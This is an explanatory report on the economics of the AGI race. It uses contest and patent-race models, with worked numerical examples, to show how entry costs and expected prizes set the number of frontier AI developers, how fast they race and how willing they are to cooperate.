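# How the cost of building advanced AI affects the number of developers and their willingness to cooperate

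## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A small number of developers are trying to build it. A developer here is any company, public laboratory or joint project that aims to build the most capable AI. Trying to build AGI is expensive. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI names five developers that led in computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. They work at or near the frontier, the capability level of the best existing systems.

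It is unclear whether the high cost of building advanced AI makes the race safer. The expense limits the number of developers, which should make restraint easier because a few developers can watch one another and talk. But if there are only two, and both expect the winner to take nearly everything, any delay by one helps the other. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a dean at the University of Chicago, recalled in the university's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that his work on the subject began with market structure: "Should there be one firm? Should there be many firms?"

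Events in the autumn of 2026 gave some support to both views. On September 29, America's technology leaders gathered around a single White House table, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but no Chinese developer did. The accord commits its signatories to safety controls and audits, with no penalties. The field was small enough to meet in one room, but as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

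Economists studied a similar problem, the patent race, long before AI. In a patent race, several firms spend on research towards the same invention, and only the first to finish gets the patent. Glenn Loury in 1979, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987 wrote some of the standard models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contained one of the first models of a race to build AI, and *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) built on it with a model in which teams must pay to compete. After a quiet spell, several papers appeared in 2025 and 2026. Those from 2025 include *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Those from 2026 include *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon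 and Menicucci, 2026), *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) and Gan's paper. Drew Fudenberg, who had co-written a patent-race paper in 1983, returned to the subject of races in July 2026 with *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies rivals whose progress may end in disaster for both.

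### Four links from cost to cooperation

The argument that runs from cost to cooperation has four links, and any of them can break while the others hold.

The entry cost (F) is the minimum a developer must spend on chips, electricity and staff before it can compete at all. The prize (V) is the value the developer expects from winning, whether in money, power or both. A developer with a one-in-five chance of winning has to weigh a fifth of the prize against everything it would spend when deciding whether to enter. Economists call a developer active if it ends up spending a positive amount rather than staying out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs at the frontier are growing 3.5-fold a year, which would quickly reduce the number of active developers if developers did not also come to expect more from winning.

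The number of active developers then affects how fast and how carefully each one works. Gan divides a developer's computing power among three competing uses: serving customers, research that makes systems more capable, and research that makes them safer. Safety effort is the money, computing power or time that a developer spends on making a system safe instead of more capable. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up. An extra rival has two opposing effects on speed. It gives developers a reason to hurry, because one more competitor might finish first. But it also lowers each developer's chance of winning and makes a small gain in speed less likely to decide the outcome, which weakens the incentive to hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on each model's assumptions.

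The number of developers, their speed and their safety effort together affect the chance of cooperation. At least in public, some of their leaders are open to it. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was open to a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, and added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Having few developers removes part of the difficulty. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, a small number of laboratories makes it easy to identify possible partners and observe a breach. The expense of setting up and checking each deal remains, because two laboratories still have to find out whether their data, computing power and discoveries fit together.

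Public money, or money that rivals put up jointly, can affect any of these points. A tax on the winner shrinks the prize, subsidised computing power lowers the entry cost, and a government laboratory adds a competitor, perhaps a more cautious one. Under pooling, rivals or states jointly pay for one project and share its results, so there is one developer to fund instead of two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several such measures, including mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public entrant. Pooling also shows that the effect can run in reverse, because an agreement to cooperate changes the cost that originally determined the number of developers.

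### The basic ideas, with everyday examples

Economists define a contest as a competition in which spending more raises the chance of winning and the losers do not get their money back. A raffle is the simplest example. Suppose two neighbours enter a raffle for a prize worth $1,000, and tickets cost $1. If each buys 250 tickets, each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $250, which is $500 in expected winnings minus $250 for tickets. The loser still pays $250, which is why economists also call this an all-pay contest.

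Buying 250 tickets each is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. With the neighbour at 250, buying 200 tickets lowers the expected profit to about $244, and buying 300 lowers it to about $245. If the two agree to buy only ten tickets each, their chances are still even and each expects $490, nearly twice as much as before. But either could secretly buy 90 instead, win nine times in ten, and expect $810. The agreement is better for both but is not an equilibrium, so keeping it requires something outside the raffle, such as trust, inspection or a penalty. Much of the economics of AI races concerns the same problem, that an agreement can be better for everyone even though each party would gain by breaking it. The difference is that research spending may bring AGI closer, while spending on raffle tickets produces nothing.

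Models often add an exponent, α (alpha), to the raffle to measure how decisive a lead is. A competitor's chance of winning is then x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all competitors, where x is what each puts in. In an ordinary raffle, α = 1, and a competitor with twice as many tickets as its only rival wins two times in three. At α = 2, the same competitor wins four times in five. As α grows very large, even the smallest lead makes winning almost certain. Polborn uses this formula, but his x measures how few restrictions a developer puts on its technology rather than how much money it spends.

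A sunk cost is money a developer has spent and cannot recover if it loses or withdraws, such as the electricity bill for a failed experiment. A data centre is only partly a sunk cost because it keeps some of its value. SpaceX, for example, already rents out part of its capacity to customers including its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A developer that has not yet entered the field considers the whole cost, and may stay out if it is high. Once it has spent the money, the sunk part is no longer a reason to stop, because stopping will not recover it. High costs can therefore keep the number of developers small without making those already in the field more willing to leave.

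Spillover is knowledge that reaches rivals without payment. For example, a gardener might try ten kinds of tomato over several summers, and a neighbour who sees the results can plant the one that did well. Knowledge spreads easily in AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists several ways this happens: publications and rumours, training on text that a leading model has produced, and studying a model's behaviour to work out how its makers built it. Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something is possible. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, arguing that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. If that is right, spillover weakens the effect of cost on the number of developers, since a follower need not pay what the pioneer paid.

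The last idea, shared catastrophe risk, sets AI races apart from most patent races. It is the chance that one developer's system causes a disaster that harms all of them. Each developer has a reason to be careful, but it considers its own potential losses and not those of the others. If three developers have equal stakes, a step that adds one percentage point of risk creates a combined expected loss three times as large as the loss to the developer that takes it. Even a deal that counted all three losses would leave out everybody else, and Gan explicitly excludes consumers and losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes from his benchmark for coordination between laboratories.

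Polborn uses the atomic bomb as a historical example. In 1942, physicists in both the American and German projects feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the American leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was above roughly three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had picked the right model of the explosion. Estimates of AI risk have the same weakness. Economists still need a number, and they commonly use a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent probability of disaster over a year (1 − e^−0.12).

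Models differ on whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's can. In Polborn's, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, whether or not it wins, and in Gan's, a catastrophe can begin at any developer. These assumptions largely determine whether adding a developer increases the danger. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the catastrophe also hits firms that never joined the race, so staying out saves a firm money but doesn't protect it from the disaster.

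### Three costs under one name

"The cost of building frontier AI" may mean any of three sums, which differ by a factor of ten or more.

The smallest of these costs for a given developer is usually that of the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. A well-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

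Most of the cost of a developer's research lies outside the final training run. A yearly research programme also includes experiments at many scales, the production of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and a minority of the total at the two Chinese companies they examined. Salaries are a further cost. A developer's whole computing budget, however, is too broad a measure, because it includes the chips that answer customers' questions. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, but for the same reason that figure is not the cost of its research.

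The cost of matching a capability that another developer has already reached falls over time, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better methods and chips. Under the access effect, a given level of performance needs less investment each year, so a developer with a moderate budget reaches it some time after the biggest spender did. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance each year, so by then the biggest spender has reached a higher level. Spillover should cut the follower's costs further, because the follower can skip experiments that failed elsewhere. The size of that saving is uncertain. Denain and Wu looked for signs of it in the accounts of the two Chinese companies and found them in one but not clearly in the other.

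Which of the three sums is the entry cost depends on how much of the prize goes to the first developer to reach AGI. If the first gets nearly everything, a developer has to pay for frontier research year after year, and a cheap copy of last year's model is not enough to compete. If a good second-best system also earns money, the cost of matching an existing system matters too, and far more developers can afford to take part. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is not the entry cost in either case, because even a follower has to pay for some research of its own.

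## How cost and reward together set the number of entrants

Developers' entry decisions can be modelled as a raffle with an entry fee. Each developer first decides whether to pay the entry cost F. Those that pay then choose how much to spend on research, and each one's chance of winning the prize V equals its share of total research spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. Fudenberg and Koh use the same kind of rule to divide profits in the leading example of their model of AI rivals.

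### Equal developers

Suppose N identical developers have already paid to enter. One of them spends x, and all N together spend X, so it expects to gain Vx/X − x. An extra dollar of spending adds V(X − x)/X² to its expected winnings, and it keeps spending until that amount has fallen to one dollar. Because the developers are identical, X is N times x, and the equation gives

x = (N − 1)V/N².

Each developer wins with probability 1/N, so its expected winnings are V/N. Its research costs (N − 1)V/N², which leaves an expected profit of V/N². In the neighbours' raffle, with two players and a $1,000 prize, each player spends $250 on tickets and expects a profit of $250.

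Developers keep entering as long as V/N² covers F. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, define the stopping point by two conditions: no firm that entered would have done better by staying out, and no firm that stayed out would have gained by entering. Here both conditions hold when N is the whole part of √(V/F). For a prize of $900 billion, the results are:

| Entry cost (F) | Entrants | Research spending by each | Research spending by all | Entry costs of all |
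|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 10 | $81 billion | $810 billion | $90 billion |
| $36 billion | 5 | $144 billion | $720 billion | $180 billion |
| $100 billion | 3 | $200 billion | $600 billion | $300 billion |

In each row, the last two columns add up to $900 billion, so the developers together spend as much as the prize is worth. They expect a small profit when √(V/F) is not a whole number. At F = $50 billion, for example, four developers enter and each expects a profit of about $6 billion.

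The square root makes the number of entrants fairly insensitive to cost. The entry cost has to quadruple to halve the field from ten to five. The field shrinks to two only when entry costs more than $100 billion, and to one only when it costs more than $225 billion.

If V and F both grow by the same factor, N does not change. Ten developers enter whether the prize is $900 billion and entry costs $9 billion each, or the prize is $9 trillion and entry costs $90 billion each. The entry cost alone therefore does not determine the number of entrants. At an entry cost of $36 billion, five developers enter if the prize is $900 billion, two if it is $144 billion and none if it is $30 billion. Suppose the entry cost started at $9 billion and rose 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in frontier training costs. If the prize stayed at $900 billion, the number of entrants would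 fall from ten to five after one year and to two after two years. To keep all ten, the expected prize would have to rise to about $11 trillion over those two years.

Developers can also overestimate the reward, which draws in more entrants just as a real increase would. If ten developers enter for a prize they expect to be worth $900 billion and it turns out to be worth $225 billion, they have together spent four times its value.

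The formula assumes, as in the raffle, that a developer's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. More generally, if the exponent α measures how decisive a lead is, each of N equal developers keeps V[N − α(N − 1)]/N² before the entry cost. With V = $900 billion and F = $9 billion again, there is room for ten developers at α = 1, 50 at α = 0.5, and two at α = 1.5. More can enter when α is low because a lead counts for less, so developers spend less on competing. The number of entrants changes far more across these values of α than it does anywhere in the table, and nobody knows the right value for AGI.

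The number of entrants also depends on how much of the entry cost a developer can recover. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, which examines firms that enter a market and then choose how much to produce, finds that if firms can recover their fixed costs, the market can be in equilibrium with quite different numbers of firms. Perhaps surprisingly, as more of the cost is sunk, the smaller numbers increasingly stop being equilibria. A newcomer that cannot recover its money has little reason to leave, so its entry is credible and the existing firms have to make room for it.

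### Developers with unequal costs

Real developers are not identical. One may have cheaper electricity, better chips or more skilled engineers, and so pay less for the same amount of useful research. Call that price its unit cost, c, and rank the developers from cheapest to most expensive. Setting the entry cost aside for the moment, developer k is active only if

c_k < (c_1 + … + c_k)/(k − 1).

A developer spends on research until another unit would cost at least as much as it adds to expected winnings. If its unit cost is so high that even the first unit would cost more than it adds, the developer does not enter. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution for contestants who value the prize differently, which is mathematically the same problem as contestants having different costs.

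If four developers have unit costs of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5, only the first three compete. The third competes because its cost is below (1 + 1.2 + 1.5)/2, or 1.85. The fourth stays out because its cost is above (1 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 2.5)/3, or about 2.07. If the prize is $900 billion, the three competitors win with probabilities of about 46, 35 and 19 percent and have expected profits of about $190 billion, $111 billion and $32 billion.

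If all four unit costs double, both sides of the condition double, so the same three developers are active, with the same chances of winning. Each spends as much money as before but gets half as much research. In this model, a worldwide rise in chip prices would therefore slow the race without removing anyone. A measure that raises costs for only some developers, such as an export control on chips, can push one out by making its costs too high relative to the others'.

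The entry cost works differently, because a developer pays it however little research it does. If the entry cost is again $36 billion, which five equal developers could each afford, the developer with a unit cost of 1.5 expects only $32 billion before paying it and stays out, leaving two. Modest differences in efficiency and an affordable entry cost can therefore leave far fewer developers together than either would alone.

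*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* notes that a contest with two or more contestants always has at least two active ones, so without an entry cost, unequal unit costs never leave just one developer. A developer whose unit cost is ten times that of its only rival still takes part. It has a one-in-eleven chance of winning and expects to keep about $7 billion of a $900 billion prize after its spending. An entry cost of $9 billion would keep it out.

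Valuing the prize highly can make up for high costs. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) analyzes the contest using each player's unit cost divided by its valuation of the prize. With three players, the one with the highest ratio drops out if its ratio exceeds the sum of the other two. In the example with four developers, the one with a unit cost of 2.5 would join if it valued the prize about 35 percent more than the others. A state that expects military power from AGI as well as commercial profit might well value it that much more, and could rationally stay in a race that a company with the same costs would leave.

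### When rivalry sets the cost

So far the entry cost has been set from outside, like a fee set by the organiser. But in the table's row with three entrants, each developer spends $300 billion in total, and only $100 billion of that is the entry cost. It chooses to spend the other $200 billion because its rivals are spending too. An outsider who sees only the total would think the barrier to entry is three times as high as it is.

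Except in the very short run, the same underlying conditions, including demand and the technology of research, determine both the number of firms in an industry and how much they spend on research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed this in 1980, as Sheldon (2008) recounts in *The Biotechnology Sector*. Economists had previously treated the number of firms as a given that determined research spending. John Sutton developed the idea into predictions about whole industries. His *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991) distinguishes exogenous sunk costs, which technology imposes on every firm, from endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose to incur to win customers.

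When the only costs are exogenous, Sutton's model reduces to the raffle. Customers spend a fixed total, S, on identical products, and each firm's revenue is S times its share of output. This is the same payoff as in a Tullock contest, so each of N firms earns S/N² before paying its set-up cost, F. Firms enter until those earnings just cover F, which makes the number of firms √(S/F). If S grows a hundredfold and F stays the same, the market can support ten times as many firms.

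Endogenous costs break this link. Suppose firms can also spend on R&D to raise the quality of their products, and customers move to better products. A bigger market makes each improvement worth more, so every firm spends more on quality, and the growth of the market goes into R&D instead of paying for newcomers. In Sheldon's account of the model, raising quality to u costs (a/γ)(u^γ − 1), where a is the price of a unit of R&D and γ (gamma) measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. If T is all that a firm sinks, set-up and R&D together, the number of firms satisfies

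N + 1/N − 2 = (γ/2)[1 − (F − a/γ)/T].

As the market grows, T grows and the bracket approaches 1. At γ = 2, where doubling a high level of quality costs about four times as much, N approaches 2.6. At γ = 10, where quality is very hard to improve, N approaches 6.9. In a large enough market, then, the number of firms that survive does not depend on the size of the market, the set-up cost or the price of R&D.

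*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a numerical example with F = 101, a = 300 and γ = 2. Firms start to compete on quality once the market reaches a size of about 1,000, when it has room for slightly more than three firms. If the market is ten times as large, the formula implies that each firm's sunk spending rises about fourteenfold and the number of firms falls to about 2.7. If the set-up cost were the only cost, the larger market would hold almost ten firms. Customers don't necessarily lose from having fewer firms, since quality rises faster than price in this example.

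There is decent evidence for the pattern in ordinary industries, including Sutton's comparison of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Supermarkets are a good test because they compete through large stores and wide selection, while small grocers compete mostly on location. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) found that the four largest supermarket chains in an American city hold at least about 30 percent of the market however large the city is, and that this minimum was stable between 1972 and 1998. For small grocers, the minimum falls below 10 percent in large markets. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) examined advertising and R&D across many markets and found support for most of Sutton's predictions.

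Genetically modified crops may be the closest precedent to AI among these studies. Sheldon describes an industry that had many small start-ups in the 1980s. In the 1990s, firms found that they needed genes, methods of inserting them and high-quality seed stock all at once, and the cost of research rose. A wave of mergers followed, and from 1998 six firms accounted for over 80 percent of American field trials. Over the same years, R&D spending was 71 percent of sales in American biotechnology, compared with about 10 percent in medicines. Sheldon calls the fit with Sutton's model "casual empiricism", and the mergers could have had other causes.

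The theory sets only a minimum level of concentration. Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that this minimum can be quite low and that an industry can be more concentrated than it requires. In Sutton's later work, which Sheldon summarises, the number of firms also depends on whether success in one line of research takes customers away from the others. If each line serves its own customers, an industry can spend heavily on R&D and still have many firms. The breadth of AI systems therefore matters. A general model that does law, programming and chemistry well competes with specialists in all three, which in Sutton's terms favours a small number of developers.

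In Sutton's model, total sunk costs rise with the prize because competitors push them up. If frontier AI follows this pattern, V and F moving together with N roughly unchanged would be the normal outcome rather than a special case. A larger prize would then lead to bigger budgets but few extra developers. Cheaper chips might not add many developers either, because the firms already in the race would spend the savings on building more advanced systems.

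### Paying up front or paying until someone succeeds

The number of entrants also affects how much each one spends, but two classic models disagree about how. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each of n identical firms pays a sum x at the start, which buys a rate of success h(x). At a rate of 0.2 a year, for example, a firm working alone would take five years on average. The first firm to succeed wins V. This is again a contest, but timing also matters. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the combined rate, multiplied by the chance that any firm has succeeded by then.

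If the rivals' combined rate is a and firms discount the future at a rate r, each firm in Loury's model expects

V·h/(a + r + h) − x.

An extra rival raises a, which reduces each firm's expected reward but not the cost of investing. In equilibrium, each firm therefore invests less when there are more firms. The first success still comes sooner, because more firms are trying.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption. Firms still pay a fixed cost to start, but most of the spending is a running cost, x a year, which stops as soon as anyone succeeds. Leaving out the fixed cost, each firm now expects

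(V·h − x)/(a + r + h).

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends more when there are more firms, the opposite of Loury's result. An extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning but also shortens the time over which it pays. Spending rises on balance because success ends the race, so a firm that succeeds gives up whatever it could still expect to gain by continuing. With more rivals, continuing is worth less, and the firm gains more by finishing now.

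A numerical example shows how much the model in which developers pay up front can differ from the one in which they pay as they go. In both, a developer's rate of success grows with the square root of its spending, and the discount rate is 5 percent a year. The prize in each model is set so that two developers each have a success rate of 0.2 a year and the first success takes 2.5 years on average. If two more developers enter and all four pay up front, each invests about 28 percent less than each of the original two did, and the average wait drops to about a year and a half. If they pay as they go, each spends about 47 percent more a year, and the average wait drops to about one year. Each developer's total spending is still lower on average than it was with two developers, because the race ends so much sooner.

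AI developers face both kinds of cost. A company that builds its own data centre, or signs a contract for years of computing power, has committed the money even if a rival succeeds first, as in Loury's model. Salaries, electricity and chips rented by the month are closer to the costs in Lee and Wilde's model. An extra rival may therefore lead developers to commit less money to new data centres while using their existing ones more intensively.

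A third possible answer is that the total amount of R&D does not depend on the number of firms. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* shows this for a model in which each firm can run several projects aimed at the same invention and firms later compete on price. Under those conditions, one developer with four teams would do as much R&D as four developers with one team each.

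All three results come from models that reduce R&D to a single investment choice, as Fudenberg and Koh note of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz. Later work on patent races let firms observe and respond to one another's progress, and in some of those models a firm that falls behind spends less. AI developers can see at least their rivals' released systems, so a model with one decision at the start probably misses a good deal of what drives their spending.

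### Why too many may enter

Loury agrees with Lee and Wilde that competition wastes money, although they disagree about spending per firm. For a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for the group because it ignores the winnings it takes from the others. If the first dollars a firm spends on R&D achieve little, more firms also enter than would be best for society. In Loury's model, firms enter until no profit is left.

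Mankiw and Whinston found the same tendency in ordinary markets and traced it to what they call the business-stealing effect. A new firm counts all its sales as a gain, but some of those sales come from customers who would otherwise have bought from another firm. Society gains little when these customers switch, yet it still pays the cost of setting up the new firm. In their simplest example, with straight-line demand and identical products, the number of firms that enter (N_e) is related to the number that would be best for society (N*) by (N_e + 1)² = (N* + 1)³. Seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. Under the same conditions, the number that enter never falls short of the best number by more than one. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) later extended the excess-entry result to industries where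 larger producers have somewhat lower costs.

The result weakens when products differ. A firm that offers something new benefits customers by more than it can charge them, and if the difference is large enough, too few firms enter. This might apply to an AI developer with a very different approach, but it would not apply to one that trains a near copy of its rivals' models.

A race that only one developer can win is an extreme case of business stealing, because any chance of winning that a newcomer gains comes out of the others' chances. In the earlier example of a $900 billion prize, if entry costs $35 billion, four developers would each expect a profit of about $21 billion. A fifth would still enter because it could expect to make $1 billion, but its entry would reduce the other four's combined expected profit by $81 billion. Those four would therefore gain by paying the fifth many times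 its expected profit to stay out, although everybody else may benefit from advanced AI arriving earlier.

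## A model of an AGI race in which investment is costly

In the raffle with an entry fee, somebody always wins and developers compete for profit. But AGI might prove too hard for everyone, and some developers may care more about building it first than about the money. The economists Naudé and Dimitri allow for both possibilities in a model they circulated as a working paper in 2018 and published in 2020. They start from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete, and ask how a government could influence the number of teams.

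### How the model works

Two teams compete for a prize worth 1. Team i wins with probability

p_i = a_i·x_i/(b_i + x_i + x_j),

where x_i is its own investment and x_j is its rival's. Each unit of investment costs team i an amount c_i, measured as a share of the prize. The number a_i, between 0 and 1, is the highest chance of success that the team's technology and skill allow, however much it invests. The number b_i measures how difficult the research is.

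If both teams face the same difficulty, the contest works like a raffle in which investment buys tickets and b is the number of tickets nobody owns. If one of the unowned tickets is drawn, nobody wins. Even a team whose ticket is drawn wins only with probability a, the ceiling. A team with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 and no rival has a 40 percent chance of building AGI if it invests 0.2, and a 72 percent chance if it invests 1.8. Its chance never reaches 80 percent, however much it invests. If b were zero, a lone team could get the full 80 percent by investing almost nothing. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) uses a similar formula and treats the leftover probability as a draw, in which no contestant secures the prize.

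The unusual part of the model is what the teams want. Each team maximises its chance of winning, and its only financial limit is that it must expect at least to break even, so p_i − c_i·x_i cannot be negative. More investment always raises the chance of winning, so a team keeps investing until it expects no profit at all. It reaches that point when a_i/(b_i + x_i + x_j) equals c_i, or in other words when the two teams' combined investment equals

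ρ_i = a_i/c_i − b_i.

Naudé and Dimitri call ρ_i (rho) the team's competition coefficient. It is the largest total investment at which team i can break even. If the rival invests more than that, team i invests nothing. Otherwise, team i invests the difference between ρ_i and the rival's investment.

When c = 1, the earlier team with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.6, so with no rival it invests 0.6 and has a 60 percent chance of success. If the prize is $900 billion, the team spends $540 billion and its expected winnings are also $540 billion, so it breaks even on average.

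If the unit cost doubles to 2, the coefficient falls to 0.2. The team now invests 0.2, at a cost of $360 billion, and its chance of success is 40 percent. Spending falls by a third and research by two-thirds, whereas in the Tullock contest doubling everyone's unit costs left spending unchanged and halved the research. At a unit cost of 4, the coefficient is zero and nobody enters. The first unit of research adds at most a/b, or 4 in this example, to the chance of winning, so a team facing a higher unit cost would lose money from the start. At any unit cost below a/b, a lone team's chance of success is a − bc.

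### Why only one team takes part

Suppose the team with a coefficient of 0.6, the leader, faces a rival with slightly worse technology. The rival has a = 0.7 and the same b and c, so its coefficient is 0.5. If the rival started alone, it would invest 0.5 and break even. But the leader can still profit when total investment is 0.5, so it invests 0.1, bringing the total to 0.6. The rival now gets back only 87.5 cents for each dollar it spends, so it has to cut back. The leader then invests more to bring the total back to 0.6, which keeps the rival's return too low, and this continues until the rival has left. The leader ends up investing 0.6, as it would have without a rival.

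Proposition 1 of the paper gives the general rule for two teams. If the coefficients differ and the higher one is positive, the team with the higher coefficient invests an amount equal to it and the other invests nothing. The two teams cannot both invest in this case, because each would need total investment to equal its own coefficient. If the two coefficients are equal and positive, the teams together invest that amount, and any division of it between them is an equilibrium. If neither coefficient is positive, neither team enters.

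The rule extends to any number of teams. The teams tied for the highest coefficient together invest an amount equal to that coefficient, split in any proportions, and the others invest nothing. If five teams tie, then, as few as one of them may invest. If the tied teams are identical, the chance that somebody builds AGI does not depend on how they divide the investment.

A small change in relative cost can reverse the outcome. If the rival in the example cut its unit cost by 12.5 percent, it would tie with the leader. A 15 percent cut would raise its coefficient to about 0.62, and the leader would drop out. The chance that anyone builds AGI would then fall from 60 to 53 percent, because the rival has the weaker technology.

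Other contest models allow more participants. Naudé and Dimitri describe their model as an all-pay contest, but in the textbook version, the biggest spender is certain to win. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), citing theorems by Ron Siegel, reports that only two players ever take part in such contests when there is a single prize and the players can be ranked clearly by cost. In a Tullock contest, several players can be active at once. Naudé and Dimitri's formula for determining the winner resembles Tullock's, so something else must explain why only one player remains in their model.

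### What changes when teams want profit

The break-even objective can keep rivals out of the race. A team that maximises profit stops investing when the next dollar would bring in less than a dollar. Its earlier dollars brought in more, so its average return is still above one dollar per dollar spent. A newcomer's first dollar earns roughly that average return, adjusted for the newcomer's own technology, and can therefore be profitable. Under the break-even objective, a team maximises its chance of winning and keeps investing until its average return falls to one dollar per dollar spent. Any rival with a worse ratio of technology to cost would then lose money on its first dollar, as long as the difficulty is the same for both.

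Naudé and Dimitri examine the effect of the objective in their Proposition 2, in which the leader maximises profit while the rival still maximises its chance of winning. The leader's best investment becomes

x_1 = √(a_1(b_1 + x_2)/c_1) − (b_1 + x_2).

With no rival, the leader in the example would invest 0.2. That total is below the rival's coefficient of 0.5, so the rival enters. In equilibrium the rival invests 0.4125 and the leader 0.0875. The table compares this result with Proposition 1 and with a third case in which both teams maximise profit, calculated from the same formula.

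| What the teams maximise | Leader invests | Rival invests | Leader's chance | Rival's chance | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: chance of winning | 0.60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Leader: profit; rival: chance of winning | 0.0875 | 0.4125 | 10% | 41% | 51% |
| Both: profit | 0.18 | 0.13 | 28% | 18% | 46% |

In the second row, the leader would expect a profit of $180 billion from the $900 billion prize if it were alone, but the rival's entry cuts this to about $11 billion. The rival has weaker technology but becomes the likely winner because it is willing to spend everything it expects to gain. If instead only the leader maximises its chance of winning, the rival stays out.

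More teams take part in the second and third rows than in the first, but total investment and the chance that anyone builds AGI are both lower. The number of active teams is therefore a poor guide to how fast this race moves.

The paper is inconsistent about which objective brings in more teams. Before presenting the model, Naudé and Dimitri write that more teams will compete if the strongest one maximises its chance of success rather than its profit. In their conclusion they write the opposite, though the sentence is somewhat garbled. The propositions support the conclusion, because the strongest team leaves room for others when it seeks profit but not when it maximises its chance of success by spending all it can afford.

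It is unclear which objective fits AI developers. Economists who study professional sport often assume that some club owners spend as much as they can on players without making a loss. A government laboratory, or a founder who thinks AGI is the most important invention in history, might behave in the same way. But investors who put up tens of billions of dollars usually want more than to break even on average, and a developer that depends on them cannot ignore profit for long. Both kinds of developer may well compete in the same race, so the second row of the table is worth taking seriously. In a later version, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) again treat the teams' goals as crucial to the result.

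### Does difficulty keep the field small?

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so difficult. They welcome this, since they expect AGI to be easier to control if fewer teams are developing it. But their first proposition does not support difficulty as the reason for the small number. It implies that only one team is active, whether the research is easy or hard, unless there is an exact tie. In the example, raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the leader's investment from 0.6 to 0.3, but there is still only one active team. The same is true when b is zero, which makes AGI as easy as the model allows.

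A rise in everyone's unit cost has the same effect. It gradually reduces the active team's investment until the race stops, but the number of active teams never falls from five to three or from three to two. The rise can also change which team is active. Suppose the rival had a = 0.6 but faced a difficulty of only 0.05, perhaps because it had found an easier approach. At a unit cost of 1, the rival's coefficient is 0.55 and the leader's is 0.6, so only the leader invests. At a unit cost of 2, the rival's coefficient is 0.25 and the leader's is 0.2, so only the rival invests.

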